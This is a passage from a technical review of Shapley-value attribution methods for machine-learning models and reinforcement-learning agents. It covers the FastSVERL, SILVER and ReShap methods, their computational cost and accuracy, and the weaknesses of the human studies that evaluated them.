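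A fast method for computing exact Shapley values for every model is unlikely to exist. Suppose the features are independent coin flips and the model outputs 1 if they satisfy some logical formula and 0 otherwise. The unconditional Shapley values add up to the model's output minus its average output, so a fast way to compute them would also give the average quickly. With n features, multiplying that average by 2ⁿ gives the number of feature combinations that satisfy the formula. Counting those combinations is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any, a problem with no known fast solution. Neural networks can represent such formulas compactly, so the argument covers them too. It applies only to exact values in the worst case, and good estimates may still take little computation.

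This argument does not apply to a forest's prediction, because the prediction is an average over trees and each tree's average output is easy to calculate from its leaves. The entropy of the forest's averaged probabilities is not a sum over trees, so TreeSHAP can't divide it among the features directly. In their planted test, Watson and colleagues instead ran TreeSHAP on a second tree model trained to predict the first model's errors.

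The redesigned games also require more computation for each coalition. Takeishi and Kawahara's game searches for the lowest anomaly score for each coalition, although their shortcut reduces the number of searches to one per feature plus one. A payoff based on the density of the known readings requires a separate density for each coalition. For k normally distributed readings, computing that density usually means solving a system of k equations, which takes time proportional to k³.

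The payoffs in SVERL's outcome game take the most computation, because each pair of a state and a coalition is a separate estimation problem. The smallest version of Mastermind that Beechey and Şimşek use has 53 states and eight features, which makes 13,568 problems. Their largest has at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states and 36 features, which makes about 2 × 10²² problems.

### How FastSVERL works

Beechey and Şimşek's method, FastSVERL, trains neural networks that can then explain any state the agent visits. To explain the probability of an action, it has four steps:

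1. Train a payoff network on states in which a marker replaces each missing feature. The network tries to predict the action's probability in the complete state. Several complete states look identical once features are missing, so the network minimises its squared error by predicting their average, which is the behaviour payoff.
2. Train a second network to output an attribution φ_i for every feature. For a randomly drawn coalition C, the attributions of its members should add up to v(C) − v(∅), and the training penalises the squared difference.
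3. Draw coalitions with the probabilities below, which favour very small and very large ones. KernelSHAP uses the same weights but fits a new regression for each case.
4. Add the same amount to every feature's attribution, so that the total equals v(N) − v(∅).

The probability of drawing C in step 3 is proportional to:

(n − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of size |C|) × |C| × (n − |C|) ]

The vote in parliament, where single parties have a payoff of 0 and pairs a payoff of 1, shows why step 4 is necessary. The best compromise gives each party 0.4, which is too much for a single party and, at 0.8 in total, too little for a pair. The three attributions add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Subtracting 1/15 from each leaves 1/3, the correct Shapley value.

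Beechey and Şimşek prove that the method gives exact values if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best fit. With imperfect networks, the correction guarantees only that the values add up to the required total. It spreads the remaining error equally across the features, so a feature that should get zero may receive a small share.

The same steps explain a predicted return, with the value estimate as the target in step 1. Outcome explanations need an extra network because they depend on what happens after the agent acts. Beechey and Şimşek define a single policy that takes the state to be explained and the coalition as additional inputs. In the state being explained, the agent chooses its action using the behaviour payoffs for the coalition, and everywhere else it follows its original policy. One value network with the same additional inputs learns the returns for all states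 and coalitions.

The value network can learn from new experience that the agent collects while following this conditioned policy. Alternatively, it can learn the return of each action from the agent's training records, then average these returns using the behaviour payoffs.

### Accuracy and cost

Beechey and Şimşek could calculate the exact values in the smallest Mastermind game. Compared with these, the estimates of the behaviour payoffs, outcome payoffs and outcome attributions all had mean squared errors below 0.01. Errors in one network made the next less accurate. For the outcome payoffs, reusing old experience was faster than collecting new experience.

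A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. This is small for a return that varies by several points, but it would matter for the behaviour attributions of 0.25 in the road-sign example.

Mastermind is also an easy test of the outcome method. Every guess fills another row of the board, so the agent never returns to an earlier state. Hiding features in one state therefore changes only one action, and the outcome payoff is an average of the agent's ordinary action values. The conditioned policy can affect more than one action when the agent can return to the same state, as in the grid where an agent without coordinates keeps bumping into a wall. The errors were low there too, but that grid has only seven states and two features.

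Beechey and Şimşek measured how the required computation grows, using grids that varied in number of dimensions and side length. The number of training updates needed to reach a fixed loss grew roughly as a power of the number of states. For a given number of states, adding features made little difference.

They then trained the networks on three larger Mastermind games. The table shows the results, where the loss is the average squared difference from step 2:

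| | 24 features | 30 features | 36 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible states (at least) | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Updates for behaviour payoffs | 1.10 million | 1.29 million | 1.18 million |
| Updates for behaviour attributions | 0.73 million | 0.78 million | 0.71 million |
| Final loss, behaviour attributions | 0.0013 | 0.0010 | 0.0019 |
| Final loss, outcome attributions | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

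The computation needed hardly changed while the number of possible states rose several thousandfold. One likely reason is that the agent visits very few of those states. All three games have 81 possible codes, and an agent that always makes the same guess in the same position follows one path per code. With six guesses per game, it can face at most 486 different boards when choosing a guess. The experiment is good evidence that FastSVERL can handle 36 features, but weaker evidence that it can handle billions of states.

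Nobody could calculate the exact attributions in these games, and the final loss is a poor substitute for comparing against them. It compares the attributions with the payoff network's estimates, which may be wrong. Even correct attributions can leave a loss above zero, as in the parliament example, where the best possible fit has a loss of 0.1. The rise in the outcome loss could therefore come from worse attributions, stronger interactions between features or the wider range of returns in longer games.

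Beechey and Şimşek report how much computation is needed in training updates because they didn't record the computing time. Someone choosing between FastSVERL and sampling coalitions for a single state would need to know that time.

Beechey and Şimşek also show one explanation from the largest game. The agent had made four guesses and was about to guess CCCB. The second, third and fourth guesses had the most influence, and the first had almost none. They find this logical because the later guesses show that the code contains one B and three Cs, which they say makes the first guess redundant.

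But the later guesses leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. The first guess was AACA, and its clue showed that one letter was in the right place, which rules out CCBC. The low attribution may still be correct, because the agent's later guesses could reveal the first clue, but the rules of the game don't confirm it in the way Beechey and Şimşek suggest. As with the swapped coordinates in the taxi example, a plausible story is weak evidence that an attribution is right.

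### Old data and changing policies

FastSVERL needs states that the current policy visits. If the agent can't collect new data, its training records come from earlier policies that may have visited different states. Beechey and Şimşek therefore weight each record by the probability of its action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. If the current policy takes an action 90 per cent of the time and the earlier one took it 30 per cent, the record gets a weight of 3.

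In the smallest Mastermind game, weighting the records reduced the error, but new data still worked better. On the seven-state grid, the weights made the error worse until the researchers rescaled them to add up to 1 in each batch. Limiting extreme weights also increased the error.

The theory behind these weights is doubtful. They are meant to correct how often each state appears, but they depend on the action. If the old policy had some chance of taking each action the current policy takes, the weights in any given state average 1, so with enough data they would leave each state's influence unchanged. The improvement in Mastermind may depend on the limited data or other details of the training.

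Beechey and Şimşek also updated the explanations while the agent was still learning. The error rose sharply when the agent's policy improved quickly if they made only one or two explanation updates per agent update, but it stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. An engineer can therefore follow a changing policy, but this may take far more updates to the explanations than to the agent.

A faster version omits the payoff network. For each coalition, it draws one stored state with the same known features and uses the action's probability in that state. Individual draws are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the smallest Mastermind game, this version halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training with exact payoffs. It saved little time for outcome explanations, where learning the returns takes most of the computation.

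Continuous states, such as a vehicle's exact speed and position, remain difficult to handle. Two stored records rarely share exactly the same values, so the version that needs less computation may find no match except the state being explained. The conditioned policy has a similar problem because it changes the agent's action only in one exact state. Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of the states the agent visits, which would bring back some of the computation and add another source of error.

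### Turning attributions into a readable policy

Even an accurate attribution describes only one decision, so an operator may prefer a simple set of rules that imitates the whole policy. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) used Shapley values to build such a set in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, with a method now known as SILVER. The method groups states with similar attributions into one cluster per action, finds states on the boundary between clusters, and fits a linear equation to those states.

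They tested it on agents trained with three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C). In CartPole, the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The resulting equations use the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation. All three reached the maximum score of 500 over ten episodes.

The results for MountainCar are harder to accept. A weak car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Li and colleagues report that the equations for PPO and A2C did better than the original agents. The PPO equation tells the car to accelerate left if this number is positive, and right otherwise:

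0.35 × position − velocity − 0.3

In the standard version of the task, the position never exceeds 0.6 and the speed never exceeds 0.07, so the number is always negative. The published A2C equation also always chooses right. A car that only accelerates right can't climb the hill, so the equations must contain an error or use rescaled features.

SILVER also assumes that clusters of attributions correspond to actions, which becomes less plausible with many actions. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the boundary states but labeled each with the action the original policy would take. They applied this to two Atari games, using a neural network to reduce the screen images to 16 features.

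Using one boundary state for each pair of actions gave 36 training examples for Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and 153 for Road Runner, which has 18. This is very little data for imitating a policy, especially as the examples are all borderline cases. In Road Runner, a decision tree fitted to these examples scored higher than the original DQN agent but chose the same action only 54.7 per cent of the time, so it is a poor explanation of that agent even though it may be a good player.

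Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the boundary states in *ReShap*. Their method records every state the agent visits over 1,000 episodes and the action it takes there, then fits a decision tree, logistic regression or linear regression to all of these pairs. It computes SHAP values to describe how the policy uses the features, but doesn't use them to choose the training data, and the trees and equations would be the same without the SHAP step.

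The table shows each simpler policy's return as a percentage of the original agent's:

| | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
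| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

The A2C agents for the two Atari games are missing because they took the same action in every recorded state, a policy that any model can imitate. Linear regression did badly because it predicts the number assigned to an action, a problem Beechey and colleagues avoid by explaining action probabilities.

Agreement with the original agent was a poor guide to performance. For the DQN agent in Lunar Lander, the tree agreed with 78.0 per cent of its actions and logistic regression with 73.0 per cent, but logistic regression's return was more than four times the tree's. A few wrong actions at critical moments can crash the lander, while many other mistakes may be harmless.

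The readable trees also differ from the ones in the table. Qian and colleagues cut the published trees to a depth of three, but used the full trees to measure returns and agreement. A person who understands the short tree may still not know what the full one would output.

### What the human studies tested

Both Atari papers include a study of whether people can follow a decision tree for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man. The 2025 study had 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning, and the ReShap study had 50 participants. In each, participants answered four questions about which action the tree would choose, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The researchers measured accuracy and response time. The ReShap paper shows the results in charts and concludes that the method preserves human comprehension and trust.

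The task in the ReShap study was mostly to compare numbers. One question gives values of 6,187.522 for feature 2, 765.015 for feature 4 and 6,892.513 for feature 12. The features have no names because a neural network produced them from the screen images. Someone could answer every question correctly without learning whether the agent was avoiding a ghost or chasing a pellet.

The questions also don't fit the tree in the ReShap paper. That tree starts by comparing feature 13 with 0.81, but the questions don't include a value for feature 13. They fit the 2025 tree, which compares features 12, 4 and 2 with thresholds in the thousands. On that tree, the values above lead to action 7 after three comparisons. The participants therefore probably saw this older tree, whose training states had been chosen with Shapley values.

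The study can't show whether Shapley values helped participants, whichever tree they saw. Qian and colleagues describe no group that used a tree built without Shapley values, or that saw the same tree with and without an attribution chart. High accuracy would therefore show only that people can follow a short decision tree.

For uncertainty, Antorán and colleagues' study of CLUE is more informative because it compared several explanations on the same task. But none of its ten participants saw SHAP values, so it doesn't show whether a list of attributions would have helped them as much as CLUE did.

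The evidence on explanations of anomalies includes Antwarg and colleagues' interviews with specialists and the clarity ratings in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Neither can show whether people find more faults with explanations than without them, and a clear but wrong explanation could lead a repair crew to a sensor that works.

A direct test would give operators alarms with known causes and record how often and how quickly they found the cause. If they were right 60 per cent of the time without attributions and 70 per cent with them, a study would need about 350 independent decisions per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For an autoencoder, the comparison group should see the reconstruction error of each feature, since these errors worked as well as Takeishi and Kawahara's game for locating altered readings and take almost no computation.
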